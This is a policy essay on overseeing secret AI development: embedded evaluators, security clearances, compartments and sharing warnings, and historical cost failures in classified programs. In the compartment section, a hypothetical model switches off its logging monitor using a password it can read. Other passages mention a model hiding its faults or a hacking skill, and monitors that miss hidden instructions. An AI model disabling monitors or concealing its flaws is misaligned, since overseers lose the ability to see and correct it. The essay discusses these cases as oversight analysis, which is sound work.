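METR had already been working inside Anthropic for two months before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people held some 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount, AI use and test scores from August 12 to October 29. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Their estimate was very uncertain, and they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

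METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes its conclusion public but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. For this assessment, it had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in the October announcement. The work began in August, so older terms may have applied.

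The public still learned something from the arrangement that it could not have learned from Anthropic alone. In August, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

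How much a company redacts seems to depend on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. All four companies let METR study their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, METR found no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The speed of a company's research is a more valuable commercial secret than most of what the report covered, but an intelligence agency might guard information about research speed and agent risk equally closely.

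### Which terms would survive classification

The desks and company laptops would carry over easily to a secret program, which would require them. METR already shares some practices with a classified program. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and staff use codenames for the most sensitive work on unreleased models. But attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May they tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information and describes both incidents as near-misses (METR, 2026). An agency could reasonably decide that evaluators should do all their work in its own building.

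Employee-like access is harder to preserve. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, but need-to-know rules discourage this. The program would have to define the evaluator's duties broadly enough to cover anything that bears on the model's safety. Otherwise, an engineer who wanted to mention the stray password could rightly decide that the evaluator was there only to test cyber skills and had no need to know.

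The ban on vetoes could not apply to public reports, because government officials decide what is classified and an evaluator who published over their objection could go to prison. The agency could still agree to a limited list of redaction categories and write it into the program's classification guide. It could also approve in advance the release of a short verdict on each model, with a statement of whether secret evidence affected it. METR's reports on Anthropic show that a brief conclusion can be useful even without most of the evidence, if readers trust the evaluator.

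Evaluators could keep the right to criticize redactions in an acknowledged program. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions and the reasons given for them. In a program whose existence is secret, a public comment like that would reveal too much, so the evaluator would need permission to send it to cleared readers outside the agency. If an agency had the right to request delays, as OpenAI does, that right would need a firm deadline, because the agency could otherwise delay a report until nobody was using the model.

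### How an evaluator gets in

Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. A government agency, or a contractor that already has clearance, must sponsor the evaluator and explain why the work requires a clearance. In practice, this lets the sponsor choose the evaluator, so a program that sponsored its own evaluators could exclude its toughest critics without refusing them access. Letting CAISI or an outside safety board nominate evaluators would be safer.

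The evaluator then fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, finances, drug use and past conduct, and investigators check the answers. A 2004 law set a goal of deciding at least 90% of applications within an average of 60 days. In late 2024 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most of the checks, reported that the fastest 90% of new cases took about 250 days for Top Secret and 140 for Secret. The agency said in 2025 that it was reducing its backlog, so recent waits may be shorter. Some applicants receive an interim clearance in weeks, but the managers of a special access program can refuse it. Only US citizens can hold a full clearance, which excludes many of the country's best AI researchers.

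A private evaluator's employer usually needs its own facility clearance. Investigators examine who controls the organization and where its money comes from, and its top managers need clearances too. The process commonly takes months. The employer needs this clearance even if its evaluators work only in a government building, although it then doesn't have to build its own secure room. Foreign income can slow the process. METR's funders include the UK AI Security Institute, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), and METR also gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. Security officials would want to know about both ties, though neither suggests disloyalty.

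US law allows universities and some nonprofits to avoid the facility clearance by lending an evaluator to an agency for up to two years at a time. This saves time, but it makes the evaluator somewhat less independent because they work under the agency's supervision.

Once the evaluator has a clearance, the example program must nominate them for its compartment, and senior officials must approve. They may ask more questions or require a polygraph. The evaluator also signs a lifelong secrecy agreement and, for the most restricted information, promises to submit related writing for government review before publishing it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without this review, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

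That promise is a serious burden for AI researchers. Years after leaving the program, an evaluator might need permission to publish a paper on a loosely related testing method. Reviews often take about a month for short pieces and much longer for books. Some good researchers will refuse to sign, and the program might then recruit mainly people who have little interest in publishing.

### Thirty days against eight months

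The early-access window in Executive Order 14409 is far shorter than the usual wait for a clearance. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on January 4, 2027, and plans to release it to trusted partners 30 days later, on February 3. The table uses assumed waits of two weeks to transfer an existing clearance and join the access list, and six months for a facility clearance. The other waits are the official averages from late 2024.

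| Evaluator | What is missing on January 4 | First day of work | Days left in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA tester already on the access list | Nothing | January 4 | 30 |
| Energy Department scientist with the right clearance | Transfer and admission | January 18 | 16 |
| Private evaluator with a personal clearance | Employer's facility clearance | Early July | 0 |
| Private evaluator who needs a Secret clearance | Background check | Late May | 0 |
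| Private evaluator who needs a Top Secret clearance | Background check | Mid-September | 0 |

The last two rows are optimistic because they leave out the time needed for a facility clearance and admission to the compartment. Even if the government met its 60-day goal, the evaluator would arrive a month after the window closed. To be ready on January 4, someone who needed a Top Secret clearance would have had to apply in late April 2026, about a month before Trump signed the order. In practice, only government testers and outsiders whom an agency had already cleared could take part.

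Thirty days is also short for the testing itself. METR spent 78 days at Anthropic, mostly on one question, with the company's cooperation. The government's cyber benchmark may run much faster because it repeats a fixed set of tests, but that kind of testing is the least likely to find something unexpected.

Uncleared evaluators can still examine a commercial model during those 30 days if its developer lets them, but they can't see the government's results. Two groups might therefore test the same model in the same month and be unable to compare what they found.

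Outside evaluators for the example program would have no such alternative, but the program would have much more time to prepare. Building a data center and training a frontier model take many months. If the agency nominated evaluators when it first requested funding, most could have their clearances before there was a model to test. A program that reaches its first major safety test with no outside evaluators has probably not seriously tried to include them.

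The government could also keep a standing group of cleared evaluators. One precedent is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have studied technical questions for defense agencies since 1960, often using classified information. JASON chooses its own members, and most of them have permanent jobs elsewhere. An AI version would need both features, plus money to keep clearances active between assignments.

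### Dependence and capture

Even JASON depends on its sponsors. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency ended its contract after the group refused to admit members the agency had chosen. Another Pentagon office took over the contract but declined to renew it in 2019, and the Energy Department's weapons agency then became the sponsor. JASON survived because more than one agency could sponsor it, but an evaluator with access to only one secret AI program would have no alternative sponsor.

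The same worry applies to the private arrangements. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them.

Money seems to be a smaller problem than authority. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its assessments, although companies supply access and free use of their models. IT之家 reported that METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic about the warning threshold, published after Gyges's essay, is some evidence that it has not become lenient. But Gyges is right about the imbalance of authority,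 and a classified program would make it worse. An agency can remove an evaluator from a roster without a public explanation, and courts have rarely reviewed the merits of clearance decisions since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

Slow clearances also push agencies toward evaluators who depend on them for income. Accenture, a large consulting firm, is one of Anthropic's other evaluators, and its federal subsidiary already does classified work. An agency in a hurry could bring in a contractor like that much sooner than a small nonprofit. But a firm that earns a good deal from government contracts has reason not to upset the agencies that award them. Congress could reduce this pressure by funding evaluators for several years at a time through a body that does not run AI programs. Anthropic has promised to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding,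 access and independence, by December 15, 2026.

An honest evaluator would also give a good program a favorable report, so one such report can't show that an evaluator has been captured. Over several years, a cleared overseer could look at how many of the tests the evaluator designed itself, whether it reported refused requests, how often it challenged redactions, and whether its findings ever delayed the program. Frequent moves from the evaluator's staff to better-paid jobs in the program would be another warning sign. None of these signs is conclusive. For example, a careful program might fix problems before they required a delay.

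Once a year, as a more direct check, a separate team could train a known flaw into a copy of the model, much as Marks and colleagues did, and give the copy to the evaluators without telling them about the flaw. If the evaluators missed it, they might just need more skill or deeper access. If their working notes described the flaw but their report left it out, the overseer would have good reason to replace them.

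## Moving safety knowledge between compartments

When an evaluator finds a fault in the example program, the finding helps only the people allowed to read it. If the agency has divided the program into compartments, engineers in the next room may run the same risk without hearing about the fault.

Compartments ensure that a spy, or an engineer who loses a laptop, can expose only the material they had access to. The need-to-know rule is manageable for a blueprint or a budget, but it works badly for safety warnings, because the person who holds a warning often can't tell who is in danger without knowing what other teams are doing, and the people in danger don't know to ask.

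### Oak Ridge in 1944

The Manhattan Project designed its bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and separated uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Most of the staff at Oak Ridge did not know what the uranium was for. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave about thirty years later, Richard Feynman described how dangerous this became.

Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, despite instructions from Los Alamos, so the physicist Emilio Segrè asked to go there. The Army refused at first, because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place. When Segrè visited, he saw workers wheeling along a large bottle of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified product the same way. They said they would. They hadn't known that it might explode until he asked about it, and the Army complained that his visit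 had upset the staff.

The danger was a chain reaction that would give off enough radiation to kill people nearby. Army officers knew that a bomb took about 20 kilograms of purified uranium and that the Oak Ridge plant would never hold so much, but they did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more easily. For uranium enriched to 50%, Feynman calculated that the plant could safely keep only 350 grams in water unless it added cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. The physicists at Los Alamos understood slow neutrons but did not know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium, and the workers who stored it had never heard of slow neutrons.

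Feynman toured the plant and found it worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but had missed another stack on the far side of the same wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so two stacks that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

Before Feynman met the plant's managers, a colonel sent word that Feynman should tell them what to do and leave out the physics. Feynman answered that people could not follow a set of rules without understanding how they worked. He added, as his director Robert Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and gave way. This account of the exchange comes from the memory of Feynman, who liked a good story, but *Feynman's War*, a study of the wartime papers by the historian Galison, dates the meeting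 to April 25, 1944, and confirms much of the technical advice.

Oak Ridge staff then set up groups to make their own calculations, and engineers began to redesign the plant. By November, Galison recounts, an Army officer named John Ruhoff had made his own estimates for some storage tanks and suggested coating them with cadmium. Feynman checked and found that the tanks didn't need it. Ruhoff was too cautious, but he could not have raised the question if he had only had a list of rules. Rules also fail in situations their writers did not expect. Feynman warned that a flood could make a safe store of uranium dangerous. A worker who knew only how far apart to keep the boxes would have no reason to worry about a burst pipe.

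The knowledge eventually became established at Oak Ridge. *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*, a history from the site's Y-12 plant, describes a research group that Dixon Callihan started at Oak Ridge in late 1945 to study safe quantities of uranium. An accident still occurred in 1958, when uranium solution drained into a drum at Y-12 and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers, all of whom survived the immediate effects.

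Back at Los Alamos, Feynman saw a similar change in a team of young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work to them, they finished nine in three months. Feynman credited the explanation for the increase, but he had also replaced a distracted supervisor, and the team had begun to run several problems at once.

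### Fogbank

Secrecy can also leave a program dependent on a few people's memories. Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. In 2000 NNSA, the Energy Department's weapons agency, began a program to refurbish the W76, which required making Fogbank again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reported that the agency had lost the knowledge to do so because it had kept few records of the process in the 1980s and almost all the experts had retired or left.

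NNSA saw the problem early and planned to open a new plant in time for two years of practice, experiment in a small surviving pilot plant, and look for a substitute material. The new plant opened about a year late, and money for the pilot plant went to other warheads. Officials dropped the substitute, partly because the Navy preferred Fogbank and partly because they were confident they could make something they had made before. The agency's own review of an earlier refurbishment had warned against that assumption.

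In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million, a third of which was spent developing a substitute after all.

NNSA denied it had forgotten anything. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said it had closed the old plant and lost experienced staff to retirement, so it had to build a production line from scratch. The two accounts both describe a missing plant and missing experts, and disagree mainly about whether the written recipe was good enough.

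Secrecy was probably not the main cause. GAO blamed poor management and did not list secrecy among its reasons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation interpreted GAO's report in much the same way, and thought bad planning had mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained workers. Classification does not stop an agency from keeping good records in a vault. But better records might not have been enough. According to a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, the original Fogbank had depended on an impurity that nobody knew was important. The new plant purified its ingredients more thoroughly, which made the product worse until chemists found the reason and put the impurity back.

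But secrecy may well have made the knowledge easier to lose. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) quoted the head of the plant's contractor as saying that the material, its composition, its use and the process for making it were classified. University chemists could not study it, and no company sold it to anyone else. If more people had worked on it, somebody might have noticed the impurity decades earlier, though there is no way to check. The example program could lose knowledge in the same way. If the three engineers who know why its logs run on separate hardware all leave, their replacements might move the logs back to save money.

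### An overseer with three compartments out of ten

Suppose the agency splits the example program into ten compartments and admits an overseer to three of them. If one compartment holds a warning, there is a 30% chance that she has access to it.

However, many warnings are split between compartments. Staff in the training compartment might know that the model tries to switch off anything that slows it down. Staff in the computing compartment might know that an administrator's password is in a file the model can read. Either fact alone could seem minor, but someone who knew both could predict the logging failure. Ten compartments make 45 pairs, and the three the overseer can see make 3, so her chance of seeing both halves of a warning is 3 in 45, or about 7%. In 21 of the 45 cases, or 47%, she sees one half and has no way to look for the other.

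The same arithmetic gives the results for other arrangements.

| Who has access | Chance of seeing a warning in one compartment | Chance of putting together a warning split between two |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer, 3 compartments | 30% | 7% |
| One overseer, 6 compartments | 60% | 33% |
| Three overseers with 3 different compartments each, forbidden to compare notes | 90% | 20% |
| The same three, free to compare notes | 90% | 80% |
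| One reviewer, all 10 compartments | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that every compartment is equally likely to hold a warning, that the two halves are always in different compartments, and that nobody chose the overseer's compartments with the warning in mind. They also assume that she reads everything, recognizes what matters and gets no information from other compartments. Managers could lower the real chance well below 30% by choosing what to show her, and she could raise it by picking the riskiest compartments herself.

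The bottom row is the most misleading, because a reviewer may not read everything she has access to. Suppose the reviewer with full access has time for only 30% of the material in each compartment. Her chance of happening to read both halves is 9%, hardly better than before. But she has a 51% chance of reading at least one half, and full access is valuable mainly because she can then look for the other half if the first one worries her.

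Compartments protect secrets for the same reason. A spy admitted to three of the ten also has a 7% chance of getting both halves of a secret split between two compartments, and a spy working as the reviewer could get everything.

### Too few people checking alignment

A secret program may have too few people looking for problems, even if it has no internal compartments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument about AGI in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025).

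Kokotajlo expected the leaders of a successful AGI project to hide it for months, for fear of a public backlash and faster competition. AI would do much of the research, so the project would need fewer people than earlier secret projects. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for determining whether the AI was aligned, meaning it had the goals and limits its developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to call in outside experts because each one might leak. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned AI that this small group believed to be aligned, because some faults would lead a model to hide them.

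Kokotajlo had once thought that openness would make the race more dangerous. He came to believe instead that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out what was happening even if the American public did not. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project was secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He proposed that companies publish and update a safety case, let their own employees criticize it in public, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to the models they use internally, while keeping the weights secret. He and Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, made some related transparency proposals in 2024.

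A calculation supports the concern about the number of reviewers. If each reviewer has a 1% chance of noticing a hidden fault, 30 reviewers have a 26% chance of catching it, and 300 have a 95% chance. But this assumes that they work independently, and people with the same training tend to miss the same things. The kind of access matters too. Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers could do little more than query the models, like the team that failed in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. A hundred cleared experts with access to the weights and training data might find more.

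The main reply to Kokotajlo is that some safety findings also reveal what a model can do or where its defenses are weak. Anyone who reads that a model concealed its skill at breaking into power companies learns that it has the skill. An attacker who reads that a monitor misses instructions hidden in computer code learns how to get past the monitor. Kokotajlo acknowledges that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thinks project leaders exaggerate the harm, because China would already know most of this information through spying and a safety case would not help China go faster.

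That answer works better for China than for criminals, who don't have a spy agency, or for other American companies. Anthropic hid much of METR's evidence about its research speed to avoid helping other developers. The reply justifies withholding particular details, but it is a poor reason to keep the number of reviewers at a few dozen. Dividing them among compartments would make the shortage worse.

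### Ways to share a warning

A program can let warnings through without removing its compartments, but each method gives up some security.

| Method | What it can pass on | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|
| A safety office admitted to every compartment | Complete warnings, including those split between compartments | One spy or one theft could expose the whole program |
| Stripped-down safety bulletins | A known fault, its general cause and the remedy | Readers may work out that a program exists or what it can do |
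| Common incident codes | Counts of faults that already have a name | A sudden rise may reveal a new model |
| Cleared exchanges between companies | Details that other engineers can question | A spy at one company learns the weaknesses of several |
| Open publication of methods but not weights | Tests and remedies that anyone can check | Rivals and attackers get them too, and nobody can take them back |

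Only the safety office can reliably put together the two halves of a split warning. Los Alamos shows the security risk such an office could create. After the war, Frederic de Hoffmann, who decided which of the laboratory's documents to declassify, got tired of walking to the library and had every document in it copied for his own office, where he kept the copies in nine filing cabinets. Feynman guessed the combination, the first six digits of the mathematical constant e, and found that it opened all nine. He only wanted material for a report, but a spy could have done the same, and during the war Feynman's friend Klaus Fuchs, who lived in his dormitory, had been passing secrets to the Soviets. A safety office should therefore be very small, read documents where they are kept instead of copying them, and record everything it opens.

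Bulletins expose much less. Intelligence agencies already write some reports with a "tearline", and the text below it leaves out sources and methods so that more people can read it. It is hard to know how much to cut. After the logging failure, the example program could send other developers one sentence: "Do not leave passwords in files a model can read." That would be safe to share, but it would have the same weakness as the colonel's rules. A developer might remove the passwords and still leave the model a maintenance tool that also switches off the logs. A better bulletin would add that training had rewarded speed, that logging slowed the model down, and that any monitor with the same effect might be at risk. A rival who read it would learn slightly more about the training, but other developers could recognize the problem in a different form.

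Incident codes reveal even less about each case. The software industry has a shared list, the Common Weakness Enumeration, which numbers each type of programming flaw. If secret AI programs used a similar list, an overseer could see that "model disabled its monitor" had occurred in two compartments, the second time months after the first team had written up its case. That would be strong evidence that warnings were not getting through. But a code can't describe a new kind of fault. Codes also wouldn't have helped at Oak Ridge, because nobody at the plant would have known there was anything to report.

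Cleared exchanges would let engineers ask each other questions, as Ruhoff and Feynman did. The Pentagon already shares classified information about cyberattacks with defense contractors, and the Senate bill's proposed threat-intelligence pilot would do something similar for AI developers. Companies may be less willing to describe their own mistakes to competitors, who could use that information to win the next contract. A government host could remove the companies' names. It could also limit each meeting to one type of fault, so that a spy who attended would learn about only that type.

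Open publication reaches the most people, including the academics and foreign researchers who will never get clearances. It suits general methods best, such as a test of whether a model tampers with its logs. The program could publish the test once it had fixed its own systems and privately warned other developers. Attackers might still use it against a company that had ignored the warning, and a rival would get a better safety test without having to develop it. Helping the rival test its models may be a benefit if they are as dangerous as the program's own.

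## Checking cost and performance claims in secret programs

Overseers also need to know when a program is late, over budget or unable to do what its managers promised. The US government usually relies on four checks for a large technology program. Analysts outside the program prepare independent cost estimates based on what similar machines have cost, and their figures are often higher than the managers'. At each milestone, a senior official decides whether the program has made enough progress to get money for its next stage. In operational tests, soldiers or other users try the product in realistic conditions, supervised by people who do not work for its developers. Finally, experts at competing companies, other laboratories and universities look for mistakes because they gain by finding them.

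A special access program can lose independent cost estimates, user testing and scrutiny from losing bidders without anyone deciding to abolish them. Analysts can't estimate the cost of a program they aren't cleared to see, and the best programs for comparison may be in other compartments. Few ordinary users can get access to take part in tests. A losing bidder often knows where the winner's promises are weakest, but can't follow the work's progress because it has no official need to know.

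Secret programs keep milestones more often, but the official who approves them may run the agency that wants the program. In 2008 this led senior officials to intervene at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds US spy satellites. The agency twice lost the power that year to approve the next stage of one of its own programs, according to *NRO Loses Decision Powers on Hush Hush Program* (2008). One of the two programs was so secret that the article could not name it.

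### The A-12 bomber

The A-12 was meant to be a stealth bomber that could fly from aircraft carriers. In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it for at most $4.777 billion, with a first flight planned for June 1990. The companies would have to pay any costs above that ceiling. The A-12 was a special access program from the start, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991).

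The Pentagon office that routinely checked large contracts initially had no access to the secret A-12 aircraft program. *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026), written by one of the office's analysts at the time, describes how it gained access. After Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four aircraft programs, security officials admitted one of Abba's colleagues to the A-12 program on March 26, 1990. He promptly told the head of the office, Gary Christle, that the contract was a disaster. Christle looked at the data and agreed that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion.

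John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, heard this estimate on April 4 and later asked the companies about it. General Dynamics admitted to a possible overrun of $100 million to $300 million, while McDonnell Douglas admitted to none. Betti believed them over Christle, whom he considered very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on this program. According to GAO, Cheney told Congress on April 26 that development would stay within the ceiling. On May 31 the Navy ordered six more aircraft for $1.2 billion. The next day, the companies told the Navy that they would miss the date for the first flight, exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb, and fall short of some performance requirements.

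An inquiry led by Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, found that the warnings had existed all along. The companies' cost-tracking systems worked and analysts had read the trends correctly, but managers did not rely on their reports. One admiral had withheld bad cost news so that it would not distract a senior official from approving the next step. In August 1989, the Pentagon comptroller's staff had also predicted overruns. Beach concluded that the existing controls would have been enough if people had used them properly.

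Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* puts more of the blame on secrecy, which kept Cheney's staff away from the program and led people to pass on information by word of mouth. Secrecy does explain why Christle's office gained access so late, but his warning still reached Betti three weeks before Cheney testified. Betti discounted it partly because Christle was so new to the program, so an overseer who gets in late may have less influence as well as less time. Abba worked for Christle and clearly admired him, but the inspector general's report confirms the $1 billion warning and faults Betti for accepting the companies' assurances.

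When the Navy cancelled the A-12 contract on January 7, 1991, it expected development to cost $7.5 billion, while the companies estimated $5.4 billion, GAO reported. The government had spent about $3 billion without getting an aircraft, according to GAO's *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* (1991). Its demand for $1.35 billion back led to more than two decades of litigation. GAO's *Naval Aviation* found that the Navy had paid $1.33 billion for six formal design and management reviews.

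### Future Imagery Architecture

In 1999 the NRO chose Boeing to build a new generation of spy satellites, called Future Imagery Architecture (FIA). Boeing had offered twice the performance at half the cost, according to Aviation Week's *1999*. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, put the planned development cost at $5 billion to $7 billion.

The declassified papers in the National Reconnaissance Office's *Future Imagery Architecture Lessons Learned* show how overseers lost track of the program. In April 2002, an independent panel briefed congressional staff on the program's problems. One staffer complained that the government and Boeing had consistently told Congress the program was on track, and that it now seemed to be years late and billions of dollars over budget.

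That summer, inspectors general found part of the explanation. Program managers had briefed Congress and other overseers at a general level of classification, too low to show problems inside the program's compartments. The slides left those problems out and nobody kept minutes, so the inspectors couldn't establish what the overseers had heard. The overseers were not fully informed, even if everyone in the room had a clearance and the briefers said nothing false.

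The program had also been giving up performance to contain costs. In 2001 Boeing and the government's managers approved changes, including a lower orbit, that greatly reduced the satellites' ability to photograph whole regions. They did not need outside consent because regional coverage was not a protected requirement. In July 2003 congressional staff were still asking when the changes had happened.

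Boeing had little reason to volunteer bad news, because almost all of its fee depended on keeping costs close to its original bid. The program had started with a reserve of about $1 billion, but most of it soon went to work outside the original plan. In May 2003, the Defense Science Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* called FIA "not executable" in its existing form. The board, which advises the Pentagon, found that most space programs began with budgets so low that cost growth of 50% to 100% was predictable. Independent cost estimates had not corrected these low budgets.

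The NRO restructured the program and promised to brief overseers at the right classification level. It also promised independent reviews of every program, however secret, and full access for a core group of staff who advised senior officials. The changes were sensible but came late for FIA. In August 2003 Boeing submitted a proposal that would have raised the contract's value to about $10.5 billion. By spring 2005 the agency's acting director, Dennis Fitzgerald, was reporting that Boeing had scored zero for performance over the previous six months.

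The government cancelled the optical satellites in September 2005. The Center for Public Integrity reported that FIA had cost nearly $10 billion by then. The loss was probably smaller because the radar satellites were not cancelled and later flew, but no official figure for the optical part alone seems to be public.

### Trailblazer and the X-ray laser

The NSA began Trailblazer around 2000 to find useful intelligence in the fast-growing traffic on the internet and mobile phones. In 2002 it awarded the main contract, worth $280 million, to SAIC. Some of the agency's specialists had already built a much smaller system, ThinThread, and thought it worked better. That September, several of them and Diane Roark, who monitored the NSA for the House Intelligence Committee, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general.

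In a classified report of December 2004, for which Thomas Drake was a source, the inspector general found that the NSA was using resources inefficiently and might be developing a less capable system that would take longer and cost much more. In 2005 the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, told senators that Trailblazer was hundreds of millions of dollars over budget. The agency ended the program in 2006, after spending more than $1 billion by press estimates. The inspector general's report became public in 2011 with most of its text blacked out, so outsiders still can't compare Trailblazer with ThinThread. ThinThread's best-known advocates helped to create it, and it never had to work at full scale.

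At Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, the main dispute was about performance. Scientists there hoped to build an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. In December 1983, after an encouraging underground test, the physicist Edward Teller wrote to President Reagan's science adviser that the laser was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, thought this was badly misleading and drafted a correction, but the director refused to send it. A year later Teller told officials that one laser the size of "an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force.

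Few people could contradict Teller because the test results were secret nuclear weapons data. But scientists with the right clearances at Los Alamos, the rival weapons laboratory, warned that beryllium in the measuring instruments might glow during the explosion and make the laser look brighter than it was. Press reports described the problem in late 1985, shortly after Woodruff resigned his post, and his unsent letters became public in 1987.

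GAO reviewed the affair in 1988 but did not settle whether Teller had misled anyone. His defenders said he had described what the laser might eventually do, which nobody had shown to be impossible. The work gradually ended by the early 1990s without producing a weapon. No complete public account of its cost appears to exist, but underground tests cost tens of millions of dollars each.

### The reconnaissance office's unspent money

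In the mid-1990s, the NRO's overseers discovered that they did not know how much money the agency had. Press reports in 1995 revealed that it had built up more than $1 billion in unspent funds, and later estimates reached nearly $4 billion. Congress had kept approving money for satellites that needed it later than planned, and separate offices kept the unspent money in their own secret accounts. Few people could see enough of the accounts to add them up. The director of central intelligence and the defense secretary, who jointly supervised the agency, removed its two top officials in February 1996.

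There is no sign that anyone stole the money. Managers could reasonably argue for a large reserve, since satellites are hard to build and almost impossible to repair in orbit, and FIA later suffered because its reserve was too small. But Congress did not know about the agency's reserve, so it could not judge whether the amount was too large, and it kept approving new money while the agency still had unspent funds.

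### Did secrecy cause the failures?

Open programs fail in much the same ways. The Army began developing Future Combat Systems, a network of vehicles, drones and sensors, in 2003. GAO warned early and publicly that the program depended on immature technology. The Pentagon cancelled most of it in 2009 after spending about $18 billion, more than any of the secret failures above. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) lists newer examples. In April 2026 the Space Force terminated a control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion. The Army is putting thousands of augmented-reality headsets into storage because they do not meet soldiers' needs.

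The best comparison for FIA is SBIRS High, a missile-warning satellite program from the same years. Its budget and many of its troubles were public, yet the Defense Science Board said the program could be a case study in how not to run a space program. Both programs had optimistic bids and too little money, and followed a 1990s policy of leaving more decisions to contractors. Secrecy was therefore probably not the main cause of FIA's failure.

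Some very secret programs have also succeeded. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, less than three years after Lockheed won the contract, and entered service in 1983, five years before the Air Force acknowledged it. Lockheed had first built two smaller demonstrators and flown them against real radars. CORONA, the first American program to photograph the Soviet Union from space, failed about a dozen times before a capsule brought back film in August 1960. Managers in both programs quickly got results that were hard to argue with, because they could see whether radar detected the aircraft and whether the film came back.

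The NRO once had a much better reputation. Kohler (2002), a former CIA officer, recalled in *One Officer's Perspective* that it had mostly delivered on time, within budget and as promised. In reply, Fitzgerald (2002), in *Commentary on “The Decline of the National Reconnaissance Office”*, described that earlier agency as three competing design bureaus, which gave it rival experts with access to the secret work. Kohler was praising an organization he had known from the inside, and large hidden reserves may have helped it stay within budget. A few years after FIA, Breaking Defense reported the NRO director's claim that all the agency's major acquisitions were on schedule and on budget. If the claim was right, the agency had greatly improved without giving up its secrecy.

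Secrecy caused some of the problems directly. Senate auditors found that requirements hidden in FIA's compartments had led to design changes that added cost without benefit. The A-12's builders claimed that the government had not shared important knowledge with them. But secrecy seems to have affected more consistently when overseers learned of the problems, as the table shows.

| Program | Early warning inside | Delay before Congress or its staff learned of it | Further delay before the program ended |
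|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray laser | December 1983 | About two years for the suspect measurements, four for Woodruff's letters | At least five years after the measurements became public |
| A-12 | August 1989 | About 10 months | 7 months |
| FIA's optical satellites | 2001 | Up to a year or more | More than 3 years |
| Trailblazer | 2002 or earlier | Little or none for at least one staff member | About 4 years |
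| Future Combat Systems (open) | 2004 or earlier | Little or none | About 5 years |

These are the earliest clear warnings on the public record, so the real delays may have been longer. Even so, most of the programs continued for years after overseers learned of their problems. A faster warning would have helped most with the A-12, where Congress learned of the overrun only after the Navy had ordered more aircraft. It would have made less difference to a program whose supporters were determined to continue. The Senate Intelligence Committee knew that the estimated cost of Misty, a stealth satellite program, had nearly doubled to $9.5 billion, but it tried and failed to end the program, according to press reports quoted in Lewis's *FIA joins Misty on SpySat Budget Scaffold*.

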